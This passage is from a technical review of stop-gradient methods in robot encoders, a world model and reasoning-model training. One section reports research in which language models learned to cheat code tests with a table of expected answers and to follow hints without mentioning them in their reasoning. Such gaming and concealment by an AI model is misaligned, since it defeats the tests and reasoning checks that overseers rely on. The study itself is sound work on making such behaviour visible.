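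Gradients from the prediction errors flow back to the patches through the same attention links. The researchers kept this gradient, blocked it, or shuffled it so that it reached the wrong patches. They then froze the encoder and trained linear probes on the patches to predict object positions and the robot's next 24 movements. In the test scenes, the target object was unusually far from its typical place.

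In the table, the forecast score is 0% for a copy of the current image and 100% for an image decoded from the true future features. The other columns give $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

| Weights of the two streams | Returned gradient | Forecast score | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Kept | 50.8% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
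| Separate | Blocked | 42.9% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Separate | Shuffled | 14.5% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Shared | Kept | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Shared | Blocked | 31.0% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Shared | Shuffled | 10.6% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When the streams have separate weights, only the returned gradient trains the patch stream. Keeping that gradient improved the forecasts and made position easier to read. It also raised the effective rank of the patch vectors, a measure of how many directions they vary in, from 23 to 117.

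But the gradient did not make the robot's movements easier to read from the patch stream. The probe scored 0.25 with the gradient and 0.34 without it, even though the patch stream without the gradient still had its random starting weights. Random networks can preserve much of an image, and with five runs per condition the difference may be chance. Still, a gradient that improves a representation for one purpose may not improve it for another.

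Shuffling gradients did more damage than blocking them on every measure. Sending a gradient to the wrong place is therefore more harmful than sending none, at least when the destination changes at random from step to step.

### How a blocked stream can still learn

With shared weights, the action probe scored 0.58 whether or not the gradient was blocked. The blocked patches could still learn because each update to the special tokens' weights also changed how the network processed the patches.

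Suppose the two streams share a weight $w$. The patch stream computes $wx$, the special-token stream computes $wz$, and the prediction is their sum. Let $w = 1$, $x = 2$ and $z = 3$, and let the target be 6. The prediction is 5, so the error is −1. With half the squared error as the loss, as before, blocking the gradient through $wx$ leaves $w$ with a gradient of −3 from $wz$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 1.3, and the patch stream's output rises from 2 to 2.6. If the patch stream had its own weight, its output would stay at 2.

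A stop-gradient between two streams isolates their learning only if the streams have separate weights. Most transformers use the same weights at every position, so even when the gradient between two groups of tokens is blocked, training on one group usually still changes how the model processes the other.

### How precise the gradient must be

The researchers also trained encoders that made each prediction from the patch itself, which gives the error a direct path to that patch. In one version, they changed only the backward pass, averaging the gradient over groups of patches and rescaling it each time to keep its overall size the same.

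| Gradient each patch receives | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average over 4 patches | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average over a quarter of the image | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average over the whole image | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| None | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Averaging over just four patches left position fairly readable but removed more than half of the action score. For action, a coarse gradient was no better than no gradient, which matches the result with special tokens.

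In these experiments, "action" means only what a linear probe can read, and the encoder never controls a robot. The researchers separately fine-tuned full robot models and tested them on simulated tasks with changed objects, layouts or instructions. Success averaged 59.5% without a prediction task, 60.8% with predictions from special tokens and 66.3% with predictions from patches. On a real robot with blurred images or unfamiliar layouts, the success rates were 46%, 52% and 71%, in the same order. These models differ in where they make predictions as well as in their gradients, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of gradients alone.

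A direct gradient path helps only if the gradient contains relevant information. In a control that kept the direct path but took the prediction targets from other scenes, simulated success fell back to 59.2%.

### Keeping attention on the right part of an image

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) used stop-gradients to protect an attention map. StarWM is a world model, a network that learns to simulate an environment so that an agent can practise in the simulation. An attention module selects the parts of each image that the simulation should track, and a separate stream handles the background.

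Three kinds of loss could train the attention module. The self-supervised losses reward features that reveal the agent's last action or stay consistent over time. The dynamics loss rewards predictable features, and the reconstruction loss rewards accurately reproducing the whole image, which is mostly background. In the full model, the dynamics and reconstruction parts receive the attention map through a stop-gradient, so only the self-supervised losses train the attention weights. The image encoder still learns from all three kinds of loss.

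Zhang and colleagues compared five settings that differed in which losses trained the attention module: self-supervised losses alone; self-supervised and dynamics losses; self-supervised, dynamics and reconstruction losses; dynamics and reconstruction losses; and the dynamics loss alone. They first tested these settings in NoisyShape, a simple environment where a coloured shape appears in front of random video frames. In all five, probes predicted the shape's colour, type and size almost perfectly, even after 15 simulated steps.

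They then ran three of the settings on tasks where an agent controls a simulated body. The table gives the average return, a measure of success, with a plain background and with random video frames. The last column shows how widely one part of the attention module spread its attention in the cheetah task with video, on a scale from 0 (a single region) to 4.16 (all regions equally).

| Losses that train the attention | Walker, plain | Walker, video | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, video | Spread |
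|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 | 0.15 |
| All three | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 | 4.15 |
| Dynamics | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 | 1.27 |

Only the first two rows differ purely in the backward pass. Removing the stop-gradients cut the walker's return with video by about four fifths, and attention became almost uniform. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which pulls attention towards the background. That is plausible, but the second setting also lets the dynamics gradient through. To separate the two effects, they would need to run the setting with self-supervised and dynamics losses on the same tasks.

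There was no difference on NoisyShape because the shape is both the part that the agent's actions change and the easiest part to reconstruct, so all the gradients favour the same region. A researcher who had used only those probes would have concluded that the stop-gradients didn't matter.

### Blocking the path from prompt to answer

In May 2026, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared a forward block with a backward block on the direct path from prompt to answer, both meant to make the answer rely on the written reasoning. For an answer token $i$ and a prompt token $j$, the two methods replace the attention score $z_{ij}$ with

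$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{(forward block)}, \qquad z_{ij} \leftarrow \mathrm{sg}(z_{ij}) \quad \text{(backward block)}$$

The backward block also stops the gradient through the values. Both apply only during weight updates, so the model generates its training answers with ordinary attention.

The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong hints without mentioning them in its reasoning. Both blocks made it mention the hint much more often. The researchers also changed the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how the answer probabilities shifted. Ordinary training made the answer depend more and more on the prompt, while both blocks kept the reasoning's influence at least roughly equal to the prompt's.

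In the second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by using a table of the expected answers. The models often revealed this trick in their reasoning after training with the forward block, but almost never after training with the backward block or ordinary training.

The forward block stops the answer tokens from reading the prompt directly during the update, so the model can predict the answer well only if the reasoning contains the necessary information. The backward block leaves the prompt available, so the reasoning can stay uninformative. Shared weights may also matter, because the answer tokens still update weights that the model uses everywhere.

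A third method supports the second explanation. It also leaves the forward pass unchanged, but lets only the reasoning tokens update the weight matrices:

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \bigl(X \odot (1-m)\bigr)\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ its weights, $b$ its bias, and $m$ is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere. This blocks most of the indirect route and revealed the cheating more consistently than any other method. So changing only the backward pass can work on this task, but blocking one attention path was not enough. The researchers did not test why.

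None of the methods stopped the cheating in the code task. They changed how visible it was.

### When to block and when to couple

Blocking a gradient protects a part of the network when that part has a better training signal of its own and the blocked gradient would pull it in another direction. The insulated backbone learns from movement tokens, and StarWM's attention module learns from self-supervised losses. If both signals pull in the same direction, as on NoisyShape, blocking makes little difference.

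Coupling is necessary when a component can't learn what it needs from any other training signal. For example, the blocked patch stream with separate weights had no other signal, so its weights stayed at their random initial values. Even when coupling is necessary, it only works if the gradient reaches the right place and comes from a relevant task.

### Did anyone edit a component?

These studies mostly measured how well a model performs or what a probe can read from it. Neither measures interventionability.

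| Study | Measurements | Component changed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Driess and colleagues | Task success, following instructions | None |
| *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* | Probes, forecasts, task success | An added path from patches to predictions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probes, returns, attention maps | Streams and attention maps swapped between images |
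| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | Content of the reasoning, effect of changed hints | None |

The added path in the second row fed each patch's output, multiplied by 0.2, into the matching special token. Removing the path after training lowered the forecast score from 40.3% to 19.7%. A model that never had the path scored 0.3%. This ablation tests only forecasting, not whether the model keeps its other abilities.

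The swap experiments in StarWM come closest to a test of interventionability. Zhang and colleagues combined the background stream from one image with the object stream from another, and took the attention map from either. In the examples they showed, changing the map moved the object and changing the background stream replaced only the background, but they did not measure side effects. The decoder also draws the object at the location given by the map, so the architecture may produce much of this control even without the stop-gradients.

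With knowledge insulation, deleting the action expert doesn't change the backbone's text output, because no backbone token reads from the expert. This would also be true without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient ensures that the action loss has not affected the remaining backbone. It doesn't make it safe to delete the backbone and keep the action expert, because the expert still depends on everything it reads from the backbone.

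A more direct test would be to repeat the StarWM swaps on NoisyShape in all five gradient settings. Probing found the same information in every setting, so any difference in how cleanly the swaps worked would show an effect of the gradients that probing did not detect.
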